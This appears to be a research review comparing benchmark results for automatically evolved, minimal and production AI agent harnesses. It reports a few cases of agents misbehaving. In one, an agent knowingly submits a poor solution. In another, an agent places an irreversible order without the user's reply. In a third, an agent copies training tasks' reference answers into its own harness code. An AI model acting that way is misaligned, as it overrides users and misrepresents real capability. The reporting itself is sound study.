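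Weak models can gain more from edits that apply automatically than from edits they have to load. In the Self-Harness experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the weakest of three models on Terminal-Bench and gained the most there. Its 132% gain on AppWorld was the largest relative gain in the study. Those edits changed standing instructions and control rules that applied to every task. So a developer who wants an evolved change to work with a weaker model should put it in the harness's code where possible. A model like Opus 4.6 usually loads and follows what it is given, so the more likely problem is that the edit covers something it already does.

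## Why gains shrink as the starting harness improves

The better a harness already is, the fewer failures an edit can fix and the more successes it can break. This partly explains why better harnesses gain less. But in experiments that vary the starting harness, gains fall more steeply than the smaller room for improvement would explain.

### Recoveries and regressions

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, split the effect of a change into two parts. Suppose the starting harness solves a share *p*₀ of the tasks. The change turns a share *r* of its failures into successes (the recovery rate) and a share *q* of its successes into failures (the regression rate). Failures make up 1 − *p*₀ of the tasks, so recoveries add (1 − *p*₀)*r* to the score, while regressions subtract *p*₀*q*. The net change is

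Δ = (1 − *p*₀)*r* − *p*₀*q*.

It is positive only if

*q*/*r* < (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀.

Take an edit that recovers 30% of failures and breaks 10% of successes:

| Starting score | Points from recoveries | Points lost to regressions | Net change | *q*/*r* must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 2 | +22 | 4 |
| 50% | 15 | 5 | +10 | 1 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | −6 | 1/9 |

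An edit that greatly improves a weak harness can make a strong one worse. At a starting score of 90%, successes outnumber failures nine to one, so an edit raises the score only if it fixes failures at more than nine times the rate at which it breaks successes. Even a perfect edit can add only ten percentage points.

Running an unchanged agent twice also produces recoveries and regressions, so measured rates need careful interpretation. Suppose an agent always solves 60% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and solves each of the remaining 30% half the time. Its average score is 75%. If it scores 75% on the first run, then on a second run it will, on average, solve 30% of the tasks it failed and fail 10% of those it solved. These are the rates in the table, and at a score of 75% the recoveries and regressions cancel exactly. A report that an edit fixed 30% of earlier failures is therefore hard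 to interpret without the number of regressions.

The formula sets bounds on what to expect but does not predict a result, because *r* and *q* can change from one harness to another. For example, an edit that duplicates a feature of a production harness may recover few failures but also break few successes. A strong starting harness can still improve. In one TransHarness experiment, the starting harness solved 73% of the tasks, and the evolved one recovered 48% of the failures and broke 13% of the successes, for a net gain of about three percentage points.

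In Lin and colleagues' AHE results on Terminal-Bench 2, evolving the harness raised the score on medium tasks from 78.2% to 88.2%, but hard tasks gained less than two points despite having more than twice as much room to improve. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few hard tasks. Still, once a harness handles the easier failures, most of those left are hard to fix.

A harness can also get worse at some tasks while its total score stays nearly the same. On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved AHE harness barely beat the seed overall. It solved about four more tasks than the seed in the code base of Django, a web framework, and about four fewer across three scientific code bases, though some of that is surely chance.

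### One search from several starting points

*HarnessOpt-Bench*, which Scale AI released in August 2026, is the most direct test because part of it varies only the starting harness. The proposer, a model running in a coding harness, receives a starting harness for another agent and can change nearly all of that harness's code.

The benchmark divides its tasks into development, validation and test sets. The proposer can see individual results and traces on the development tasks, but only the total score on the validation tasks. It can request up to 100 evaluations on each of these two sets, but the total task runs on each set cannot exceed four times the set's size. After the proposer chooses a final harness, a server runs it three times on the test tasks, which the proposer has never seen.

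The result is a normalized gain, the improvement divided by the room above the starting score. If *S*₀ and *S*₁ are the test scores before and after,

*g* = (*S*₁ − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀).

A harness that goes from 40% to 55% has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, so *g* is 0.25.

The core experiment has 180 runs: five models, each in three coding harnesses, on four benchmarks, with three runs of each combination. Besides Terminal-Bench 2.0, the benchmarks are OfficeQA (questions about business documents), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection of documents) and GAIA (multi-step questions for a general assistant). For GAIA and Terminal-Bench, the group then repeated the whole experiment from other starting harnesses. A "stub" is a skeleton that cannot do the task at all, and OpenCode is an open-source coding agent. Each row averages 45 runs, and the last column follows from the two before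 it:

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Starting score | Mean normalized gain | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub | 0% | 0.310 | 31.0% |
| GAIA | OpenCode | 47.5% | 0.163 | 56.1% |
| GAIA | Research agent with tools | 59.6% | 0.023 | 60.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub | 0% | 0.309 | 30.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple shell loop | 24.1% | 0.132 | 34.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 38.0% | 0.019 | 39.2% |

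A fall in the raw gain would be no surprise, since a better harness has less room above it. The normalized gain already allows for that. Dividing the formula for Δ by 1 − *p*₀ gives

*g* = *r* − *q* × *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀).

Without regressions, *g* would equal the recovery rate at any starting score. When *g* falls, either the proposers are recovering a smaller share of the failures or regressions are subtracting more from *g*.

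On Terminal-Bench, regressions alone cannot plausibly explain the fall. If the recovery rate had stayed at 0.309, the edits to the shell loop would have had to break 56% of the tasks it solved, so the recovery rate must have dropped. On GAIA, constant recovery and regression rates fit the results more closely. A recovery rate of 31% and a regression rate of 16% would give the observed 0.163 for OpenCode and about 0.07 for the research agent, somewhat above the observed 0.023.

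The last column shows how much the starting point matters. The searches that began from the GAIA stub ended at 31% on average, far below OpenCode's unedited score.

The two smallest gains are best treated as roughly zero. Each is about one point, which is less than one test task is worth. The 45 runs in each row also share one measurement of the starting score, so a small error in that measurement would shift the row's whole average.

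These averages hide some successes. With Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code as the proposer, the GAIA research agent gained 0.19, or nearly eight points. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the proposer, the agent got slightly worse in all three coding harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, the best of the 15 combinations improved on OpenCode by only 0.05. So a strong proposer can sometimes improve a harness that others can't. Better models may increase these gains. The Scale AI group tested five releases from two model families over an eight-month period, and newer releases were almost always better proposers. But those tests used weak starting harnesses, so they don't show whether newer models are also better at improving strong ones.

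Each benchmark has only three starting harnesses, and they differ in design as well as in score. Some designs may be harder to edit.

### How mature was the strongest start?

The Terminal-Bench result for OpenCode needs correcting before it is used as evidence about production harnesses, because the starting harness was not the standard release. The researchers compiled OpenCode from source and connected it to the model through a generic client, which made it slower. This version scored 38.0% and ran out of time in 45 of 111 trials, compared with 9 for the standard release. Elsewhere, *HarnessOpt-Bench* reports that the standard release scored 60.7% on the same test tasks with the same solver.

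The proposers therefore started from a weakened version of a production harness. Another version of the same program scored almost 23 points higher, but the proposers' changes gained about one point on average. They may not have been able to edit whatever made the connection slow. If they could, they missed a large and fairly ordinary engineering problem. Either way, their small gain does not show that the harness had nothing left to improve.

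It is also misleading to rank harnesses on a single scale from weak to mature. The group ran five existing harnesses, unmodified, on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | OpenCode | Goose | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA | 72.7% | 50.5% | 71.3% | **73.4%** | 68.7% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 43.4% | 61.5% | 65.7% | **70.1%** | 43.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | **60.7%** | 43.4% | 39.3% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
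| GAIA | 46.9% | 20.7% | **50.8%** | 17.2% | 20.2% |

The tiny mini-SWE-agent leads on two benchmarks, though only narrowly on OfficeQA, and comes last on GAIA. The solver was DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the first two benchmarks and a different model on each of the others, so the rows differ in model as well as task. Still, the formula depends on how well a harness suits the task. A production coding harness may leave plenty of room for improvement on work it was not built for, as Claude Code and Codex did in the game experiments described earlier.

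### What the proposers fixed in weak harnesses

In one run on BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Opus 5 fixed a basic flaw in the starting harness's search tool, which returned only the first 512 words of each document. One question asked for the title of a 1980s television episode, which appeared deep inside a blog post that opened with a different subject. The post came up in the agent's search results dozens of times, but the agent never opened it and guessed wrong in all three attempts. Claude Opus 5 changed the tool to include the passage that best matched the query, and all three attempts then succeeded. This change would probably help with any document search, but a harness with a decent search tool already has it.

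Other gains came from using more computation. In one OfficeQA run, each of the last three edits added one parallel attempt per question, raising the number from three to six. On three of the four benchmarks, the evolved harnesses with larger gains tended to use more tokens per task.

The proposers seldom studied failures in detail. They requested full traces in only seven of the 180 runs, and those that spent more of their actions reading results tended to achieve less. That seems to conflict with the Meta-Harness experiment, where raw traces helped a great deal. But this is partly a comparison between models, since Opus 5, the best proposer, spent about 1% of its actions reading results and GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest, about 6%. A weak harness may also have gaps so obvious that proposers can find them without traces. If so, close reading should matter more for a strong harness, which the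 core experiment did not include.

The improvements carried over only partly to other solvers. The group ran every final harness with two models that were not used in the search. On OfficeQA, the harnesses from the best proposer had a normalized gain of 0.67 with the original solver, 0.46 with Grok Build 0.1 and 0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini. On Terminal-Bench, the best gain fell from 0.28 to about zero with both new models. GAIA was an exception because the stub fails with every model, so any working harness counts as a gain. Even there, some harnesses scored zero because they sent a setting that the new model's interface rejected. All the GAIA harnesses by GPT-5.6 Sol failed with one of the two new models for this reason.

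The final test score usually fell short of the best validation score. This matters more with a strong starting harness, where the whole gain may be smaller than the shortfall. The proposers also did no better in their own companies' harnesses than in shared ones. Native harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex won 10 of 20 comparisons with OpenCode, and against mini-SWE-agent they won 6, lost 13 and tied one. A better proposer model would therefore seem to improve the edits more than a more elaborate harness around it.

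### Why recovery gets harder

A drop in the recovery rate makes sense if the easy failures are fixed first. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by running each task many times with the harness before and after a Meta-Harness search. This was meant to show whether a better harness solves new tasks or only solves more reliably the tasks that the original sometimes solved.

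On LawBench, where the agent predicts criminal charges, the evolved harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25.1 points. With the starting harness, the agent had solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. With the evolved one, it still solved 49 of these, plus seven others. The 49 shared tasks account for 21.0 of the 25.1 points, so most of the gain came from tasks that the agent could already solve some of the time. Once a harness makes the agent solve such tasks reliably, further gains have to come from tasks that it consistently fails.

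Two other tests by Kim and colleagues were at opposite ends of the range of starting scores. In diagnosing diseases from symptoms, the starting harness already succeeded so often that there was little room for improvement. In predicting the ingredients of chemical reactions, there was plenty of room, but the evolved harness still never solved 68 of the 100 tasks. A low starting score therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain.

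Sometimes an edit does make new tasks solvable, typically by giving the agent information it could not reach before. One question in HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several articles, is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness repeated the question as its second search, and in 128 attempts it never found the article on the producer, George Litto. The evolved harness searched for the name it had just found, which led it to the article in 125 attempts and to the correct answer in 122.

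But such repairs did little for hard HotpotQA questions. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 70.7% of them with the starting harness and between 70.7% and 73.2% with two evolved ones. The larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.0% with the starting harness. Harness evolution helped more on hard AppWorld tasks, where it raised the share solved at least once from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. AppWorld lets the agent act and see the results, so a harness has more ways to help there.

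Room for improvement alone does not explain why some models gain more than others. In the SWE-bench Verified results of Lin, Wu and colleagues, the largest normalized gain, which adjusts for each model's room for improvement, was 0.05 for Qwen3-32B, 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.24 for Qwen3-235B, the mid-strength model.

### Does Evo-Bench agree?

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models could improve a minimal harness that had only a shell tool and a way to submit an answer. Each model had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted the tasks, and the final test used 448 tasks that the nine models never saw. The best evolved harness raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 achieved by a set of human-built harnesses, one for each type of work.

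Every run began from the same harness, so this is not a direct test of whether better harnesses gain less. But that harness was much further behind the human-built ones in some types of work than in others:

| Type of work | Seed | Mean of nine evolved | Best evolved | Human-built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 37.1 | 46.5 | 46.7 |
| Office | 38.4 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| General | 48.4 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 56.3 |

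The large gains came in search, where the starting harness had no web tools and the proposers added them. A production harness that can already search the web could not gain this way. Office work started further from a perfect score than general tasks but improved less. The gap between the starting harness and a good existing one seems to predict the gain better than the gap to a perfect score.

The general tasks are a partial exception to these pessimistic results. Two evolved harnesses beat the human-built one, so a human-built harness is evidently not an upper limit. However, the lead was only two tasks out of 64, and Huang and colleagues ran each evolution once. They also chose tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, so gains on *Evo-Bench* should be larger than on an ordinary set of tasks. Because they chose the tasks using harnesses evolved by four models, the selection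 may have favored the kinds of edits those models make. Three of the four models then took the top three places.

Another experiment kept the seed harness fixed and varied the solver. With GLM-5.2 as the proposer, the overall score rose from 13.9 to 29.2 with a small Qwen solver, from 29.7 to 43.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 38.0 to 48.4 with GLM-5.2 itself. The normalized gains were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.17, so they hardly fell even though the starting score nearly tripled. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, by contrast, a better starting harness reduced normalized gains sharply. One plausible reason for the difference is that a stronger solver still lacks the web tools missing from the seed harness. If so, the gain depends less on how low the starting score is than on whether the harness lacks something an edit can add.

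With Qwen3.7-Max as the proposer, the score of the strongest solver, GLM-5.2, fell from 73.4 to 46.9 on general tasks. By the formula, the evolved harness must have made the agent fail at least 36% of the tasks it had solved before. A drop this large could not have happened with a weak starting harness, because the agent would have solved too few tasks to begin with.

The same risk grows during a search, since each round usually starts from a better harness than the first. Qwen3.6-27B raised its validation score from 33.0 to 49.7 in ten rounds. It then added a faulty verification step that crashed 159 of 160 tasks, repaired most of the damage, and submitted a version that scored 45.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 46.5 in the third round but submitted a version that scored 42.6. Some of these differences are noise, as identical versions of Qwen's harness varied by 2.2 points. Kimi K2.7 Code handled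 the problem better, restoring its best version, from round 13, after seven more changes brought no improvement.

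## Small, evolved and production harnesses compared on the same model

If gains shrink as the starting harness improves, it matters how far ahead production harnesses already are. On many benchmarks, Claude Code and Codex hardly beat a tiny program running the same model, despite the extensive engineering Anthropic and OpenAI have put into them.

### Production harnesses without a user

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this expectation directly. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, estimates each model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It normally uses two harnesses of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe is a more elaborate harness in which, before every action, one subagent gives advice,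 several others propose actions, and a third group rates the proposals.

METR compared ReAct with Claude Code on Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex on GPT-5. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, as one would expect if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

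The test slightly disadvantaged the products. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger of METR's two harnesses for its model. Both products also ran without the user they are designed to work with. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more "if you want". In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, noticed that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway, where a user might well have stepped in. A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the result, since quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed it.

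DeepSWE's tasks require long changes to real code bases, but its leaderboard can't show how production harnesses compare. Every current entry runs on mini-SWE-agent, according to Epoch AI, which republishes the results. In the talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026), an engineer at Datacurve, the company behind the benchmark, reports that mini-SWE-agent performed about as well as the models' native harnesses. That result comes from a pilot on ten SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so a single task changes the score by ten percentage points. The small harness may also hold some models back. It makes them edit files through bash, although OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on particular editing tools, as VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* points out.

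VentureBeat also describes a difference in the task prompts that could distort any comparison of harnesses. The SWE-Bench Pro prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests, and the DeepSWE prompt does not. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran new tests in more than 80% of their runs on DeepSWE, but in only 28% and 18% on SWE-Bench Pro. The instruction is the likely cause, although the tasks also differ. A very similar rule against editing test files produced most of the gains for Siqi Yang and colleagues, but here the instruction may have discouraged the useful habit of writing new tests.

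The choice of harness clearly matters on some benchmarks. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents write the rules and behavior of video games, Claude Code had the highest solve rate for every model in the harness comparison, while Codex used the fewest turns. Claude Code was also the most expensive harness with Qwen-3.8-Max, but the cheapest with another model. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the standard release of OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 24 points on Terminal-Bench. A small harness sometimes does as well as a production one, but it may not on a new kind of task.

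### Similar scores at very different costs

Two harnesses can solve the same number of tasks and still be very different to use. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran three open-source coding harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger relative of Terminal-Bench, with the models Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5. They gave all three nearly the same system prompt, so the differences come mostly from tools, context handling and control code:

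| Harness | Tasks solved, Qwen / MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen / MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% / 38% | 28,000 / 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% / 46% | 841,000 / 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% / 46% | 1,148,000 / 1,547,000 |

The scores differ by at most eight points and the token counts by a factor of about 40, but both figures need caveats.

The true differences between the harnesses may be larger than the measured ones. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the largest gap runs from 0 to 18 points in OpenCode's favor. On *HarnessOpt-Bench*'s terminal tasks, the same three harnesses were up to 21 points apart. All three are full-sized coding agents, so the study does not show how a minimal harness would have done. It also does not show how Claude Code or Codex would have done.

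The factor of 40 is probably too high, because Goose's token count may leave out most of the text it resends with each call. Goose reports only a single total, while for the other two harnesses Vats and Golev added up prompts, replies and cached text. With Qwen, Goose solved 48% of the tasks at 28,000 tokens per solved task, or about 13,500 per attempted task. An average attempt took 18 turns, which leaves about 750 tokens per turn. That would hardly cover the system prompt and tool descriptions that a harness normally resends with every call. Vats and Golev mention accounting as one possible contributor to the gap, though they consider the ratio robust. They counted tokens for OpenHands and OpenCode using the same method, and those two differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

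Each harness failed in similar ways with both models. By the study's classification, OpenHands submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 14 of its 100 runs and used up its turns in another 12. OpenCode and Goose never submitted such solutions, but OpenCode ran out of time or hung in 20 runs. OpenCode also took about two turns per task in which it neither changed a file nor ran a new command, roughly ten times as many as Goose. These turns don't affect a benchmark score if the task eventually passes, but they make the user wait longer. An agent that confidently submits wrong work also needs closer checking than one that gives up.

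### From 49 lines to the level of Codex

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, by the independent researcher Qiankai Xu, gives the fullest comparison of a seed harness, an evolved harness and a production harness. The seed is a 49-line Python file with a short system prompt, a bash tool and a loop that stops when the model replies without a tool call. It copies every command's full output into the conversation and has no time limit for commands, no compaction and no error recovery.

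The same model, running in the same harness, both solves the tasks and edits the code, as in SICA. Each of the five iterations works like this:

1. The agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks.
2. It receives the complete records of these attempts, the graders' output, and a notebook that it keeps from one iteration to the next.
3. It edits any part of the harness. It may add up to 500 lines in the first iteration, and the limit falls to 100 by the fifth.
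4. The loop accepts the new version if it runs. No step checks whether it scores better than the old one.

Xu introduced the limit on new lines after exploratory runs in which the harness accumulated rules that each fitted only one task. In one run, the code grew from 49 to 1,210 lines.

Mixing benchmarks forces each edit to serve very different kinds of work. Besides Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro, the agent faced GAIA2 (requests in a simulated phone whose apps keep receiving new messages), OfficeQA Pro (calculations from old US Treasury bulletins) and τ³-Bench banking (conversations with a simulated bank customer). Xu then tested the final harnesses on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks. The two GPT models also ran in Codex, and the two GLM models in Claude Code. The scores are averages over the five benchmarks, with 95% intervals in brackets:

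| Model | Seed | Production | Evolved | Evolved minus seed | Evolved minus production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | +0.1 (−3.8 to 4.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | +1.1 (−2.1 to 4.5) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | +0.8 (−3.1 to 4.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | −17.5 (−22.5 to −12.6) |

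With three of the four models, an agent that started with a minimal harness wrote one that scored as well as a production harness. A run of five iterations cost between $23 and $650 and usually took 9 to 14 hours.

The production harnesses set a fairly low bar with these three models, scoring only one to five points higher than 49 lines of Python. With Sol and Flash, that lead could be chance. Codex raised Luna's score by 8.3 points, so Luna had the most to gain from a better harness, but it was also the one model that failed to write one.

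Xu repeated the whole evolution only for Sol. The three resulting harnesses averaged 60.7, 61.0 and 60.2, but this close agreement is probably partly luck. Their scores on single benchmarks varied much more, with standard deviations of three to five points. If these variations were independent, the averages should have had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, rather than the observed 0.4. For the other models, the intervals reflect only the choice of test tasks, not how much the results could change if the evolution were run again.

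### Four repairs that production harnesses already have

Most of Sol's gain came from having fewer runs end in an error or run out of time. Errors fell from 7.0% of runs with the seed harness to 1.8% with the evolved harnesses, and timeouts fell from 3.8% to 0.7%. The share of runs that finished with a wrong answer rose slightly, from 33.5% to 36.9%, because a run that no longer crashes can still be wrong.

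Xu traced the score change to these three kinds of failure by pairing runs on the same task. Preventing errors contributed 2.5 of Sol's 5.0 points and preventing timeouts the other 2.5, while turning wrong answers into right ones contributed nothing. Codex's lead over the seed divides almost the same way, with 1.7 points from errors, 2.0 from timeouts and 0.2 from wrong answers. On these tasks, the professional harness was better mainly because it had fewer errors and timeouts, and the evolved harness caught up by reducing them as well.

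Four mechanisms did most of this work:

- **Output truncation.** All four models added it in the first iteration. In a password-recovery task, GLM-5.3 ran nearly the same command with the seed and in Claude Code, and it printed about six megabytes both times. The seed put all of it into the conversation, the next request exceeded the model's input limit, and the run ended. Claude Code saved the output to a file, showed the model a preview, and passed.
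- **Time limits for commands.** With the seed, GLM-5.3-Flash started a mailing-list service and waited over 12 minutes for a command that never returned, until the task's time was up. The evolved harness stopped the command after 238 seconds, and the model then started the service in the background.
- **Compaction.** All four models added some form of it in the first iteration. The two GPT models' harnesses delete old messages (in two of Sol's three runs they only shorten them), and the two GLM models' harnesses keep every message but trim long tool outputs.
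- **A completion check.** The seed ends the task whenever the model replies without a tool call, even if it has not yet written the required file or sent the required message. Three models added a step that returns such a reply and asks whether the work has been delivered. Luna never did.

Claude Code and Codex already truncate output, limit commands and compact conversations. The completion check, by contrast, mostly repairs a mismatch between the seed and the benchmarks. In ordinary use, a plain reply reaches the user, but in the banking tasks the customer sees only what the agent sends through a tool. Codex made the same kind of mistake in two of these runs, ending the conversation with a plain reply instead of the tool that closes it.

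Sol also invented a review step for tasks that need no conversation. When the agent thinks it has finished, the harness clears the history and has the model review the result with only the task and the files. According to the notebook, this is because a model that can still see its old reasoning tends to repeat it when rechecking its work. In one Treasury question, the agent had computed 42,587 million euros. During the review, the model found that a later bulletin had revised the figures, and it corrected the answer to 44,174 million.

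The review shows no benefit in the totals, though the idea is sensible and the example is good. The review ran on nearly every task of this kind, but fixing wrong answers contributed nothing to Sol's average gain. The evolution run that never developed the review had the highest average of the three.

GLM-5.3 provides the best evidence that an evolved harness can do more than prevent breakdowns. Of its 5.3-point gain, 3.3 points came from tasks it had previously finished with a wrong answer. The interval for those 3.3 points runs from 0.1 to 6.6, so it barely excludes zero.

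### Five benchmarks the agent had not seen

Xu also tested one of Sol's evolved harnesses on five benchmarks that played no part in its evolution. The table shows all ten, with the original five first. There, the evolved score is the mean of the three runs:

| Benchmark | Seed | Codex | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.7 | 78.2 | 84.7 |
| GAIA2 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 42.7 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 66.4 | 63.7 | 65.3 |
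| τ³-Bench banking | 51.4 | 45.9 | 52.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| *New:* SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| *New:* DeepSWE | 62.3 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| *New:* BrowseComp-Plus | 34.0 | 93.0 | 90.0 |
| *New:* APEX-Agents | 49.6 | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| *New:* Claw-Eval | 68.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |

On the five new benchmarks, the evolved harness averaged 12.5 points more than the seed and finished within a third of a point of Codex. The gain over the seed was larger than on the benchmarks the harness evolved on, but almost all of it came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34 to 90.

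In BrowseComp-Plus, the agent searches roughly 100,000 web pages stored as files. A broad search can print tens of millions of characters, and the seed harness passes them all to the model, which ended the run on 65 of the 100 tasks. The evolved harness passes a shortened version, and the model then narrows its search. With this harness, the model answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly. The seed's failure to shorten search output effectively accounts for the whole average difference between the two harnesses.

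On the other four benchmarks, the evolved harness scored 1.6 points higher than the seed on average, with an interval that includes zero, and Codex scored 1.2 points higher than the seed. The seed and Codex each solved 33 of the 53 DeepSWE tasks, and the evolved harness solved 36. The seed, a 49-line program, therefore came very close to Codex on four demanding benchmarks, two of them for coding, but scored 59 points lower than Codex on the fifth.

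A strong model needs little help from its harness on most tasks, so different harnesses usually get similar scores. The difference can be enormous, though, when a task triggers a failure that one harness prevents and another does not. The average difference over several benchmarks therefore depends mostly on how many of them trigger such a failure. This is probably the best explanation for the conflicting comparisons of unmodified harnesses.

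### The history that deleted the customer

The seed harness never deletes anything, so it cannot lose the user's requests. Compaction introduced this risk. In GAIA2 and the banking tasks, the user's requests reach the model as tool results, so a harness that deletes old messages can delete the requests too.

In one of Sol's evolved harnesses, compaction started in 11 of the 74 banking runs, and the first round always deleted the customer's requests. Only one of the 11 runs passed. In seven, the conversation then continued until it reached the 200-step limit.

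Luna made the same mistake on a much larger scale. Its first version of compaction reliably kept only the system prompt and the task description. The agent had to look up needed information again after losing it, so its runs grew longer. Luna read the records, concluded that the model was repeating useless steps, and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over three iterations. On GAIA2, in 89 of 100 runs, the final harness deleted a request that the model had already seen. Across the five benchmarks, the share of runs that timed out rose from 6% to 31%.

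The loop accepts any version that runs, so no step in it could stop this. Comparing each version with the seed on a few dozen tasks would probably have exposed the problem by the third iteration. The episode also qualifies the finding by Lin, Wu and colleagues that the choice of proposer makes little difference, because their proposers mostly wrote instructions, which a solver can ignore, while Luna rewrote the code that selects the solver's input.

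Luna could still improve its held-out score in exploratory runs at maximum reasoning effort, with only Terminal-Bench tasks to learn from. The score rose from 51.7% to 62.1% whenever it had at least two iterations. Luna seems to have had more difficulty diagnosing failures from five kinds of task at once, though the lower reasoning effort in the main experiment may have contributed.

### A rule based on one order

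A stronger model also broke its harness, though it did so later and gave a more reasonable argument. After the five iterations, Xu gave Sol and GLM-5.3-Flash two more iterations on Claw-Eval, which includes tasks with images and video. Sol's harness had been failing these tasks because the model kept viewing the same frames until it ran out of time. The new versions limit how many images the model can view and set a deadline for delivery. On the 34 held-out image and video tasks, Sol's score rose by 10.4 points and GLM-5.3-Flash's by 17.0.

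Each of these two iterations also reran 20 tasks that the model had solved before, to protect earlier abilities. Four came from GAIA2, and three of those four failed in the last iteration. In one failure, the agent asked the user a question, got no reply, and placed an order that it could not undo. According to the message tool's description, a successful call ends the agent's turn. Sol inferred that the harness should enforce this and added a rule that ends the task as soon as the agent messages the user.

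In one category of GAIA2 tasks, the situation changes after the first message and the agent has to carry on. The rule makes these tasks impossible. The agent solved 8 of the 20 held-out tasks in this category before the rule and none after it. It also failed the one timing task it had previously solved. In the three categories that the old tasks covered, the number of solved tasks stayed at 38. The overall GAIA2 score fell from 47 to 38.

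The proposer's rule was reasonable, since it followed the tool's own description and would have prevented the mistaken order. But the proposer had no example of a task that the rule would break. Four old tasks cannot represent five categories, and because this was the last iteration, no later batch revealed the damage. Users of a production harness do many more than five kinds of work, so its regression suite has to cover all of them to offer the same protection. Adding more tasks without covering every kind is not enough.

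Xu's exploratory runs show how an agent working from less evidence at a time can write overly specific rules. With the same total number of attempts, Sol evolved a harness on GAIA2 in batches of 12 or 24. The smaller batches produced a higher score on the training tasks (55.0% against 48.3%) but a lower one on held-out tasks (47% against 54%). With batches of 12, the agent had copied texts and reference answers from the training tasks into its code. With 24, it had learned how to format replies and write tool arguments. The copying is stronger evidence than the scores, since these were single runs and others on GAIA2 with identical settings differed by up to 13 points. The best batch size therefore remains uncertain.

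### Does an equal score make an equal harness?

Xu describes the successful evolved harnesses as "on par" with Claude Code and Codex. This is fair for average scores, since the interval for the difference lies within five points of zero for all three models. The averages can be treated as equivalent if five points is unimportant, but the intervals don't rule out differences of two points or more.

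With Sol, the evolved harness beats Codex by 6.5 points on Terminal-Bench and trails it by 10.3 on GAIA2, so neither could simply replace the other. The direction of each difference is the same in all three evolution runs. Codex starts services inside its own terminal session, so they stop when the session ends, and it fails tasks that need a server to keep running. The evolved harnesses take longer over each call to an app's tools, so they miss deadlines in GAIA2. These differences cancel out only because the average gives both benchmarks the same weight. A developer who mostly sets up servers would find the evolved harness clearly better, while one whose agent has to answer messages on time would prefer Codex.

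The average can also hide a serious defect that rarely affects a run. The harness that deleted customers' requests scored 60.7, slightly above Codex. Even if all 11 affected banking runs had passed, its average would have risen by less than three points. On the other four benchmarks used to evolve it, compaction started in at most 1% of tasks. In real use, people keep sessions open for hours and add requests as they go, so the same defect could well be the first thing they notice.

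Harnesses with similar scores can also differ in cost. The harnesses from Sol's first two evolution runs averaged 60.7 and 61.0, and the runs used similar numbers of input tokens, but solving the training tasks cost $622 in the first run and $189 in the second. The first run's harness trims old messages before every call, so the provider can reuse much less cached computation. The second run's harness leaves the history unchanged until it exceeds a threshold, and about 90% of its input came from the cache. At the prices Xu used, an input token that misses the cache costs more than 12 times as much as a cached one. The instructions to the proposer never mentioned cost, so nothing in them directed the agent to look for this problem.

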